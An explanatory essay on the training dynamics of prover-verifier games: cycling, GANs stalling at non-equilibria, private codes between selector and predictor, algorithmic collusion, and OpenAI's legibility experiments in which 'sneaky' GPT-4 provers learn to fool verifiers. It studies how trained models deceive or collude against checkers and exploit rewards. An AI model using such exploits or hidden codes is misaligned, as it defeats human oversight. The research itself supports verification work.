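The strict equilibria from the discussion of signalling matter again outside zero-sum games. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that under the same family of learning rules, only a strict equilibrium can be asymptotically stable, meaning that paths starting nearby stay nearby and converge to it. The proof shows that learning preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points can't shrink onto an equilibrium in which every player randomises over all their actions. A longer argument covers the other non-strict equilibria. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that randomised equilibria are also unstable with finite steps and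 noisy feedback, for any schedule of step sizes.

A complete and sound protocol isn't a strict equilibrium, yet Anil and colleagues proved that gradient play reaches such a protocol in the binary erasure channel. Their losses are logarithmic, so the theorem about strict equilibria doesn't formally apply, but the more useful difference is that the resting points here form a line. Once the prover reveals every true claim, the verifier treats an erasure like a "0", and how often the prover reveals false claims no longer matters. Each frequency below 100% gives a separate resting point. A prover nudged along this line stays where it was pushed, so no single point is asymptotically stable. The line as a whole still attracts, and the verifier's rule is the same everywhere on it.

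The impossibility theorem in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* also depends on the shape of a set of equilibria. Its example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the space of all strategy pairs has no hole, unlike the loop, no continuous process can draw the whole space onto the loop, and some starting points must lead elsewhere. That game is a rare special case, but a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria holds for a set of games with positive volume, and for approximations as loose as about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

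Both versions of the theorem cover only deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies, so they don't apply to training on random batches or against saved opponents. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that learning always ends at a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't predict what a particular prover and verifier will do.

### Stable points that are not equilibria

When training does settle down, the place where it settles may fail the Nash test. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, describe a whole family of zero-sum games in which this happens. One member is

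$$f(x,y)=x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2,$$

where the first player chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the second chooses $y$ to make it large. At $(0,0)$ the second player could gain by moving in either direction, because $f(0,y)=\tfrac12y^2$. But gradient play spirals in to $(0,0)$. Whenever $y$ moves away from zero, $x$ moves towards $-y$, and that reverses the second player's gradient.

As in the example from Jin and colleagues, this point is at least a Stackelberg equilibrium with the second player leading. In a game that isn't zero-sum, gradient play can converge to a point that isn't even that. Suppose the second player's loss is $-f-x^2$ instead of $-f$. The extra term doesn't contain $y$, so both players' gradients are unchanged and play still spirals in. If the second player led, the first player's best response would be $x=-y$. The second player's loss would then be $-\tfrac12y^2$, so it could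 lower its loss by moving away from the point. If the first player led, the second would have no best response, since it could always lower its loss by moving further out. Gradient play therefore converges to a point that is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a Stackelberg equilibrium in either order.

Gradient play can also move away from a Nash equilibrium. If both players want $\tfrac12x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$ to be small, $(0,0)$ is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by moving away from it on its own. But moving together to $(1,-1)$ would lower the loss from 0 to −1. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that gradient play avoids such points from almost every start. Babbling between a prover and verifier who share a goal is unstable for much the same reason. In zero-sum games, by contrast, every equilibrium where each player's own loss curves upwards attracts gradient play.

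GANs provided the first evidence about large networks. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proved that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium. In the paper's example, the generator can't spread its output as widely as the real data. The discriminator learns that extreme values are usually real. If the discriminator then stayed fixed, the generator would gain by shifting all its output to one side, and the discriminator would have to change in response.

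They also trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image collections for 200,000 generator updates each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. If the networks had been at a Nash equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six experiments the loss fell rapidly, and the generated images lost all their quality.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined the points that training reached on a simple mixture of two bell curves and on two collections of small images. They measured how both players' gradients changed around each point and found clear rotation. Most of the points were stable, but the generator was always at a saddle of its own loss rather than a minimum, so its loss would have fallen in at least one direction if the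 discriminator had stayed still. They compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays in the middle despite gravity if the saddle turns fast enough.

These GANs still produced good images, so Berard and colleagues questioned whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium. It probably doesn't, but I wouldn't assume the same of verifiers.

A user keeps the generator and throws the discriminator away, so it doesn't matter that the discriminator fails once frozen. In a prover-verifier game, the user keeps the verifier, and provers can go on adapting to it.

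Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker standard, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may readjust a little after each change by the generator. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes the parameter that controls how much it can readjust. The result is a Nash equilibrium if no readjustment is allowed, and a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator leading if readjustment is unlimited.

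### A chase between two styles

A prover and verifier can cycle like $x$ and $y$. Suppose a helpful prover writes correct solutions, half of them short and half long, depending on the problem. A sneaky prover writes incorrect solutions and can make each one short or long. The verifier can't follow the reasoning, so it scores solutions by length alone. Let $s$ be the share of the sneaky prover's solutions that are short, and let $d$ be the verifier's score for short solutions minus its score for long ones. The two scores average 0.5.

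The sneaky prover's reward is the average score of its solutions, $0.5+d(s-\tfrac12)$. The verifier's reward is the average score of correct solutions, which is always 0.5, minus that of incorrect ones. The sneaky prover therefore wants $d(s-\tfrac12)$ to be large and the verifier wants it to be small, which is the game $xy$ again. With very small steps, one lap looks like this:

| Sneaky solutions that are short | Score for short | Score for long | Average score of incorrect solutions |
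|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 22% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 78% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 78% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 22% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

At the start, most incorrect solutions are long, so 83% of the short ones are correct and the verifier learns to rate short solutions as more likely to be correct. The sneaky prover then writes short solutions until most of them are incorrect. The verifier learns to rate long solutions higher instead, the sneaky prover goes back to writing long ones, and the cycle repeats.

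The verifier looks best in the second and sixth rows, where incorrect solutions average 0.42 and correct ones 0.50. In the second row, this result depends on the sneaky prover not having adapted yet. If training stopped there and the verifier stayed fixed, a sneaky prover that wrote only short solutions would score 0.64.

The rotation also depends on the helpful prover keeping its style. If it adapted to raise its score as fast as the other prover does, both would end up writing only short solutions, and length would carry no information.

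### Damping the rotation

Berard and colleagues list several remedies that people use when training GANs. The table shows how these remedies affect the game $xy$ when training starts at distance 1 from the equilibrium with step size 0.1.

| Method | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 145 |
| Alternating steps | About 1 |
| Average position over all alternating steps | At most about 0.02 |
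| Simultaneous steps with a penalty on each player's own position ($0.05x^2$ and $0.05y^2$) | 0.007 |
| Extragradient steps | 0.007 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.006 |

Averaging works because positions on opposite sides of the cycle cancel out. In the two-style chase, the average verifier gives short and long solutions the same score, so the sneaky prover has no preference to exploit. For neural networks, the safest way to average is to save verifiers from different stages of training and average their scores. Averaging their weights takes less compute, but the resulting network doesn't necessarily give the average of their scores.

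Replay keeps the old opponents instead. Suppose training proceeds in rounds, and in each round the verifier learns from scratch how often solutions of each length are correct. If it trains only on the latest sneaky prover, which wrote nothing but short solutions, it gives short solutions a score of 0.33 and long ones a score of 1. The sneaky prover switches to long solutions and gets a perfect score, and the same thing happens in the other direction every round. If the verifier trains on all the earlier sneaky provers together, the sneaky prover's scores from the second round onwards are 1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.56 and so on, settling towards 0.5. (Language-model training has used replay too.)

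Replay works here because the verifier fits the whole pool of opponents in every round. If it took only small gradient steps against the average of past opponents, replay would make the rotation in $xy$ worse. Each step would respond to the opponent's past positions instead of its current one, and this delay would widen the spiral.

Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls each player back towards a reference point, so the effect of earlier updates fades. Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalising the discriminator's gradients or adding noise to the data makes GAN training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The regulariser in the recurrence theorem only softens a player's reaction to its accumulated payoffs, in which old payoffs count as much as recent ones.

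Extragradient and optimistic methods both adjust each step for how the gradient is about to change. An extragradient player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from its original position. An optimistic player avoids the extra gradient calculation by assuming that the gradient will keep changing as it just did, so it steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In a game where the gradients rotate around an equilibrium, either correction points slightly towards the equilibrium.

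The choice of remedy can also decide which equilibrium training reaches. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, compared standard algorithms on small zero-sum games with many equilibria. R-NaD pulls each strategy towards a reference that it periodically resets to the current strategy, while CFR⁺ averages past strategies. In a simplified poker game, R-NaD reached an equilibrium in which the first player bluffs 18% of the time, and CFR⁺ reached one with 7%. Leal then tested both on 180 randomly generated games. In the 162 games where both converged, R-NaD always found the equilibrium with the most evenly spread probabilities, and CFR⁺ found a less even one in 94% of those games. Both algorithms are deterministic, so random seeds can't explain the difference.

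When the reference was fixed and the pull toward it was weak, learning kept cycling in several of Leal's games. The starting reference also influenced which equilibrium R-NaD reached.

In a zero-sum game this choice has limited consequences, since every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs against a perfect opponent, but a prover-verifier game has both good and bad equilibria. A pull towards uniformly random behaviour would favour babbling, because players who babble at random incur no penalty. A mild pull may still be harmless. Label smoothing in the binary erasure channel is a mild pull of this kind, and gradient play still reaches the sound protocol.

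When length is the only feature the verifier uses, the equilibrium at the centre of the cycle is a verifier that ignores length and gives every solution 0.5. Damping the cycle removes a weakness that the sneaky prover could exploit, but the verifier still has to learn to judge the content.

### Fluctuation on the image task

In the search for the blue plus, the verifier has something to check. Anil and colleagues used simple alternating updates because earlier work had found that these did as well as more sophisticated algorithms in adversarial games. They suspected, however, that advances from GAN training could help.

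The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues trained the networks from four random seeds, tested frozen verifiers from different points in training, and reported the best checkpoint from the best run. That verifier accepted every true claim. It accepted no false claims from a prover trained further against it, and about 1% of false claims when the researchers optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim in both tests.

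The fluctuation is consistent with the prover and verifier repeatedly adapting to each other. The prover might find one kind of patch that looks like a blue plus, the verifier might learn to reject it but become more lenient towards another kind, and the prover might then switch to that kind. But random batches could also make performance fluctuate, and so could the training schedule, which gave the prover more updates whenever the verifier was doing well. Testing saved copies of the networks against each other could help distinguish these explanations. If the networks were cycling, later verifiers would again accept patches from old provers that the verifiers in between had learned to reject. Random fluctuation wouldn't produce such a regular pattern.

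Choosing the best checkpoint makes the training method look more reliable than it is. Suppose a verifier's accuracy under attack swings evenly between 90% and 99%. The best checkpoint scores 99%, but someone who stopped training at a random moment would get about 94.5% on average. To find the best checkpoint, they would have to attack many frozen verifiers, as Anil and colleagues did.

The choice casts less doubt on the selected verifier itself, which stops changing once it is frozen and did withstand those attacks. In the two-style chase, the same kind of test would reveal the weakness of the verifier from the second row, because a sneaky prover trained further against it would soon write only short solutions and score 0.64. Choosing a checkpoint for its accuracy against the current prover would miss this weakness, because a verifier in the chase appears most accurate just before the prover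 adapts.

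## When prover and verifier agree without checking anything

A verifier can earn a high reward without checking anything if the prover reliably sends it the right answer. We call an outcome collusive when both networks do well and the verifier checks nothing, whether or not either has anything like an intention to collude. The verifier then accepts whatever the prover sends, unlike in a babbling equilibrium, where it ignores the prover.

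A prover and verifier may agree without checking anything because training rewards both for the same thing, or because they arrive by chance at a private code that conveys the answer without any evidence for it. If they interact repeatedly, they may also learn to compete less because each would retaliate if the other competed.

### When both networks want the right answer

Anil and colleagues trained a verifier with a fully cooperative prover that shared the verifier's loss. When they attacked the verifier, it accepted every false claim on both tasks.

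On the binary erasure channel, 14 of the prover's 16 messages are erasures, which it can send with any claim. An honest prover might send message 5 with true claims and message 9 with false ones. A verifier that accepts 5 and rejects 9 then makes no mistakes, but a dishonest prover could get a false claim accepted by sending 5. A sound verifier has to reject all 14 erasures, and shared rewards give it no incentive to do so. If each erasure were equally likely to end up accepted or rejected, the verifier would reject them all in about one training run in 16,000.

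On the image task, the verifier's final classifier sees only what its windows show, so the prover can't send it the word "blue". The prover can still signal the color by where it points the windows. For example, it could point them at any patch with a lot of blue when the plus is blue, and off the edge of the image, where the verifier sees only zeros, when the plus is red. Anil and colleagues don't describe the code their cooperative pair used, but any code of this kind would fail in the same way.

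A prover and verifier can settle on a code, such as message 5 for "true", that lets the verifier accept claims without checking them. In the ordinary game, the prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier even when the claim is false. Once the verifier trusts message 5, the prover starts sending it with false claims, and the code stops working. A prover rewarded for honesty doesn't do this, so the code survives. The verifier then only repeats the prover's judgement and gives no protection if the prover is wrong or dishonest.

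### How a choice of words can give away the answer

The same problem arose in selective rationalisation, a method for explaining a text classifier's decisions. One network (the selector) picks a few words from a text, and another (the predictor) classifies the text from those words alone. Training rewards both networks when the label is right. Researchers hope the chosen words will be the reasons for the classification.

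Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, explained how the choice of words can leak the label instead. Suppose the selector may show only one word of each review:

1. The selector reads the whole review and works out whether it is positive or negative.
2. It shows the first word if the review is negative and the last word if it is positive.
3. The predictor looks at where the word came from and gives the matching label.

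The pair is as accurate as the selector would be alone, but the selected words don't explain the prediction. The pair would be just as accurate if the selector showed a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Such a code can develop without anyone designing it. Because the two networks share a goal, a small accidental link between a word's position and the label helps both, so training strengthens it.

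Yu and colleagues looked for these codes in reviews of how beers look. They made a leak easier by giving the selector a label that another classifier had predicted from the full text. They then measured how well one network could classify the reviews from the chosen words and how well another could from the remaining words.

| Method of choosing about eight words | Accuracy from the chosen words | Accuracy from the rest |
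|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Selector that knows the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same selector with an adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector's words were almost as informative as the full text, which gave 87.1%. But the words it left out contained more evidence than those left out by a random selection. A selector that picked out the real reasons would have left out less evidence, so the result is consistent with a private code.

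Yu and colleagues also found signs of a code in an earlier method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, whose selector doesn't receive the label. The selector tended to choose colour words such as "yellow", and accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. They suspected that it used some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. This is weaker evidence, because a beer's colour may be a real reason for liking how it looks.

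The adversary in the table is a third network trained to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector gets a higher reward when this network fails, so it has to include the real evidence in its selection. But the predictor could still get the label from a code in the selection without using the evidence.

### How a pair gets stuck on poor evidence

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) describes another failure, in which a selector and predictor keep each other from leaving a poor choice. Suppose each text has two sentences, and sentence 1 is the better guide to the label. The predictor does badly on a sentence it hasn't learned to read. In the paper's example, both players have the following loss.

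| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. If the selector has always shown sentence 2, switching to sentence 1 raises the loss from 2 to 10, because the predictor has never seen that sentence.

The numbers also show how large the trap is. If the selector shows sentence 1 with probability $p$ and the predictor chooses the better of its two options, the loss is

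$$\min\left(20-19p,\ 2+8p\right).$$

This rises from 2 at $p=0$ to 7.3 at $p=2/3$, then falls to 1 at $p=1$. A selector that starts at any $p$ below $2/3$ therefore learns to show the worse sentence every time.

Yu and colleagues proved that the loss has this shape in general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the selector's probabilities. The best predictor gives the lowest of these lines at each point, so the loss under the best predictor is the minimum of several straight lines. That minimum is concave, meaning it bulges upwards in the middle, and its low points are at the ends, where the selector has fully committed to one choice. Adding a response term to the selector's gradient wouldn't help, because the players share a loss, which makes the term zero when the predictor is at its best response.

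They then deliberately set up the conditions for this failure. They pre-trained a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually describes the beer's appearance, and then trained the pair to judge aroma or palate instead. Human annotators had found the real reasons for those judgments in the first sentence of at most 0.5% of the test reviews.

| Passes through the data in pre-training | First sentence chosen (aroma) | First sentence chosen (palate) |
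|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 63.9% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 83.1% |
| 20 | 80.5% | 100% |

In the worst case the pair still classified 75.6% of reviews correctly, so its accuracy gave little sign that the explanations were worthless.

Yu and colleagues also added a false clue by putting a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the label most of the time. When the mark matched the label 70% of the time, the palate pair chose the first sentence in 24.3% of reviews. At 75%, it chose the first sentence every time, even though better evidence was still in the text, and its accuracy was 80.0%, down from 83.9%.

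Their remedy adds a predictor that reads a weighted blend of the whole text, so the selector can learn about sentences the main predictor hasn't seen. With the 75% mark, this cut first-sentence choices from 100% to 22%. After 20 passes of pre-training on the first sentence, however, the palate pair still chose that sentence 97% of the time. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that the remedy needs tuning and can't guarantee that a pair will stop agreeing this way.

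### Adding a prover that exploits the code

Another way to break a private code is to train a prover that uses it to mislead the verifier. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used three networks in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Arthur, the verifier, sees a small part of an image and either names the image's class or answers "don't know". Merlin chooses parts that help Arthur get the class right, and Morgana chooses parts that lead him to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the part.

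Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every image contains some sea and some sky. Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana then shows Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then no longer use the code, so Merlin starts showing the boat or the island itself.

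Wäldchen and colleagues measured how informative Merlin's choices are by their precision. Among all images that contain a part Merlin chose, precision is the share that belong to the same class as the image the part came from, averaged over Merlin's choices. When both classes are equally common, an uninformative part such as the sea scores 0.5.

They proved a lower bound on precision from two error rates that anyone can measure. Let $\epsilon_c$ be how often Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class and $\epsilon_s$ how often Morgana convinces it of the wrong one, each taken for the class where the rate is higher. Then

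$$\text{precision}\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+k\,\epsilon_s/B},\qquad k=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

Here $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate $\alpha$ measures how often Morgana fools Arthur on images that contain a part Merlin uses for the other class, relative to Merlin's success with such parts. The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ is large when some set of features is concentrated in a few images of one class but spread across many images of the other.

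If both error rates are 5% and the classes are equally common, the bound depends on $k$ as follows.

| $k$ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

At $k=20$ the guarantee is worthless, because an uninformative part would already score 0.5.

An example with 14 images shows why $\kappa$ has to be in the bound. In class A, six images each show a different fruit, and a seventh shows six fish. In class B, six images each show one of those fish, and a seventh shows all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for class A and a fish for class B. This code works on 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can exploit it only on the other two, so both error rates are 1/7 even when she attacks wherever she can. But each fruit and each fish appears once in each class, so the precision is 0.5. The code would also mostly work against the adversary that reads what Merlin leaves out,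 because an image of a single fruit has nothing left once Merlin has shown the fruit.

Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ stays small and $\alpha$ doesn't get close to zero, but they can't confirm this for a given dataset. They conjecture that features like the fruit and fish would be hard for Merlin to find even if a dataset contained them. The later *Neural Concept Verifier* acknowledges that neither quantity can in general be estimated from data, and uses the theory only to motivate its design. In the original experiments on handwritten digits, the bound always stayed below the measured precision, which is consistent with the assumption. It was close to the measured precision for large parts of the image and well below it for very small ones.

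Wäldchen and colleagues tested the effect of the adversary, Morgana, on census records. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature of each person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur inferred the person's sex from the choice of feature. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide the sex again, but accuracy then dropped to 45%, close to chance, so the pair could no longer both discriminate and hide it.

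They had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. Merlin could otherwise have used them to reveal the sex, and Morgana can't attack a feature that really does indicate the class. The protection also depends on Morgana's strength, since an auditor whose Morgana is weaker than a company's Merlin could miss a code that the company's networks are using.

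### Collusion through repeated play

Players with competing interests can also collude if they meet often enough. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pricing algorithms compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action will earn in each situation. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high with strategies that included a limited period of punishment, followed by a gradual return to cooperation. The result held with unequal costs or demand, different numbers of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty.

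High prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because algorithms that had failed to learn to undercut each other would also charge them. The punishments matter because they can make undercutting unprofitable.

Something similar could happen between provers that check each other's work. Suppose two provers each submit a flawed claim in every round, and the verifier can't find the flaws alone. A prover earns 1 if the verifier accepts its claim, plus 0.4 if it exposes the flaw in the other's.

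| | Other prover stays silent | Other prover exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 0 |
| Expose the flaw | 1.4 | 0.4 |

In a single round, exposing the flaw always pays. But suppose the game continues, each prover answers an exposure by exposing every later flaw, and a reward in the next round counts $\delta$ times as much as one now. Staying silent is then worthwhile if

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 1.4+\frac{0.4\,\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta\ge 0.4 .$$

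If the punishment lasts only one round, $\delta$ must be at least 2/3. In either case, both provers earn 1 per round and the verifier accepts only flawed claims.

Provers can collude in this way only if each can see what the other did, remember it and earn rewards in later rounds. The provers that Anil and colleagues trained meet none of these conditions, because each claim is a separate game and the message depends only on the current input. Provers could meet them in a long debate about one claim, or if they kept a memory from one claim to the next.

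A truce between the provers also requires an outcome that is better for both than competing. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version of debate, each of two provers is trained to get the verifier to choose its answer. If the verifier has to pick one answer, any gain for one prover is an equal loss for the other, so no truce could benefit both.

Merlin and Morgana don't have exactly opposite losses, so a truce is conceivable, but Morgana gains nothing from holding back when Merlin has only sea and sky to show. Suppose Arthur gives equal weight to each prover's messages. If Morgana attacks every time, Arthur minimizes its log loss by following the code half the time, so Morgana fools Arthur on half of its turns. If Morgana attacks only half the time and otherwise follows the code, Arthur follows the code two thirds of the time. Merlin does better, but Morgana now fools Arthur on only a third of its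 turns.

The learning rule also matters. Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, and other learners may behave differently. Ordinary gradient learners usually defected in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and provers in gradient play may similarly keep exposing each other's flaws. They could stop if they were trained to anticipate each other's learning, as LOLA learners do.

### Two provers that plan together

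Provers with the same loss don't need punishments to cooperate. Hammond and Adam-Day analysed such a game, based on multi-prover interactive proofs. The two provers can agree on a joint strategy beforehand, including a shared source of random numbers, but can't communicate while the verifier questions them. Soundness then requires the verifier to withstand every pair of provers, including pairs that have coordinated false answers in advance.

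A map-colouring example shows how a verifier can manage this. A country is surrounded by a ring of five others, so the map has ten borders. Three colours are not enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours, but the provers claim to have a three-colouring that does. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both countries. It asks the second prover for the colour of just one of them, also picked at random. It rejects the claim if the first prover names the same colour twice or the two provers disagree.

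A single prover could pass by naming two different colours every time. With two provers, the second prover's answers define a colouring of the whole map, and at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. If the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to repeat a colour or contradict the second prover about at least one of the countries. The verifier therefore catches the lie at least one time in 20, so the provers have at most a 0.6% chance of passing 100 rounds, however they plan their answers. But if the second prover could hear the first prover's answers, it could repeat them and they would pass every round.

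Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, when a valid proof system exists, the valid multi-prover systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of their game. These equilibria are correlated, so the provers can base their choices on shared random numbers. The theorem uses the same loose tolerance as the single-prover theorem. In theory, cross-examining provers extends what a verifier can check from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose true claims have proofs that can be exponentially long. But cross-examination can be hard to learn. On a graph-comparison task, verifiers learned to work well with one prover, but adding another removed the benefit.

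The proof treats the two provers as one player that chooses a joint strategy. Ordinary training gives each prover its own gradient, so they can get stuck in the same way as the selector and predictor. If an attack works only when both provers change their answers at once, they may never find it, and the verifier will look sound because the provers coordinated badly. A proper test would optimise their strategies together while still hiding each prover's questions from the other.

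## What happened when language models were trained as provers and verifiers

In the most detailed experiment with language models, the verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. In several related experiments, verifiers drifted towards giving every answer the same verdict. None of these experiments trained the verifier to anticipate the prover's reaction, as a leading verifier would.

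### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family for both players. They split the school mathematics problems so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones, and a prompt told the prover whether to be helpful or sneaky. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier starts again from its initial weights.
2. The researchers collect solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
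3. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem.
4. The prover also starts again from its initial weights. Reinforcement learning then trains it to get high scores from the new verifier in whichever role it has.
5. Training stops once the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. The new prover's solutions then join the mix for the next round.

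Nothing else carries over from round to round. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so solutions from new provers replace some of the older ones.

The verifier's loss on a correct solution $z_+$ and an incorrect solution $z_-$ to the same problem $x$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(V(x,z_+)-V(x,z_-)\right),$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. (A small extra term keeps the scores centred on zero.) If the verifier gives every solution the same score, its loss on each pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it scores the correct solution one point higher, the loss falls to 0.31. The verifier therefore gains nothing by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

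### Closer to fictitious play than to a leading verifier

Kirchner and colleagues' theorem concerns a verifier that leads, but their training procedure does something else. Call the initial prover $P_0$, and let $V_t$ and $P_t$ be the verifier and prover from round $t$, counting from 1. Then roughly

$$V_t\in\mathrm{BR}_v\left(\text{mix of }P_0,\dots,P_{t-1}\right),\qquad P_t\in\mathrm{BR}_p(V_t).$$

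The verifier in this procedure has the lowest loss against provers that were responding to earlier verifiers. A verifier acting as leader would instead choose the $V$ with the lowest loss against $\mathrm{BR}_p(V)$, the prover's best response to $V$, which doesn't exist yet when the verifier trains.

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of the other's past play. The verifier here does this, at least approximately, but the prover faces only the latest verifier. In that respect, the prover behaves like the follower in a game where the verifier leads.

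The difference between fictitious play and leading can be large. In the earlier example, where the verifier could move a weak spot, a verifier trained on old messages would move it as far from those messages as possible, while a leading verifier would put it where the true claim is most convincing.

If the verifier can learn a perfect rule, the two procedures can reach the same result, because a perfect rule has the lowest possible loss on any mix of solutions. But a rule that recognises only the attacks in a particular mix does just as well on that mix. Each new prover finds solutions that fool some of these narrower rules, so the next verifier can't rely on them. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and describe their aim as an approximate local equilibrium.

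### Exploits took longer to find

Within each round, both roles became steadily more convincing to the current verifier. The sneaky role eventually found incorrect solutions that scored as well as correct ones, but it needed more training steps to do so in later rounds. The helpful role's accuracy rose and then fell towards the end of a round, possibly because the two roles shared weights, so training the sneaky role to be wrong also affected the helpful one.

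The shared weights could also have slowed down the sneaky role, which would have made the verifier look more robust than it was. To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that were always sneaky, using three different rewards. These attacks also took longer against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. These results measure how much training it takes to find an exploit, but they don't rule exploits out, because an attack that failed within 8,000 steps might have succeeded with more.

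The relative size of the two models mattered at both extremes:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The sneaky role needed more steps in later rounds |
| Equal | The verifier didn't become more robust |

When the prover was trained with the smallest verifier, one of its solutions opened with many sentences about "useful notations" and then answered a question about a father's age with a sum of money. A verifier that weak may be unable to check anything, in which case training would not reward the prover for making sense. When the prover and verifier are the same size, Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can simulate the verifier's mistakes too easily. They couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

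Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as solutions from the initial model, which solved far fewer problems. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved even more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the prover's loss of accuracy when its solutions are kept readable a "legibility tax".

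### Three ways to reward the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. *Signed relative convincingness* compares each solution's score with the average for its batch. Solutions below average earn −1 whatever their answer. Above-average solutions earn their score if the answer fits the role, and lose that amount if it doesn't. *Correctness-gated convincingness* pays the verifier's score if the answer fits the role and −2 otherwise. In *iterative Goodharting* there are no roles, and the reward is just the verifier's score. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start optimising for it.)

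The table shows what a sneaky solution would earn in a batch whose average score is zero, and the last column shows what it would earn without roles.

| Solution | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, score +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct, score +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Incorrect, score −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, score −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

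The theorem requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any that doesn't. The correctness-gated reward meets this condition. Signed relative convincingness violates it, because the sneaky prover earns −1 for an unconvincing incorrect solution but −0.5 for a convincing correct one. Yet signed relative convincingness worked best in practice. With the correctness-gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to find an exploit fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only in round 5.

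The reward values may explain why. Under the correctness-gated reward, a sneaky prover can raise its reward from −2 to −0.5 just by giving a wrong answer, even an unconvincing one. Its accuracy did drop quickly, while its solutions became convincing more slowly. Under signed relative convincingness, an unconvincing wrong answer gets the minimum reward, so the prover has to keep writing solutions that the verifier scores highly.

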